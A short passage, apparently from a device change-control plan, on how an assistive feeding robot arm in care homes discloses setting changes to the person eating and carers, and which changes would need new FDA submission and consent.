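Before the first meal after a change, the arm announces the old and new settings and offers to restore the old one if it is still safe. The carer receives a monthly list of changes, and the maker publishes a summary for all homes.

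The plan does not cover giving drinks, using a camera to judge when someone has swallowed, training on data from other homes or retraining the control policy. Each of these changes would probably need a new FDA submission, and each would also need fresh consent from the person eating.
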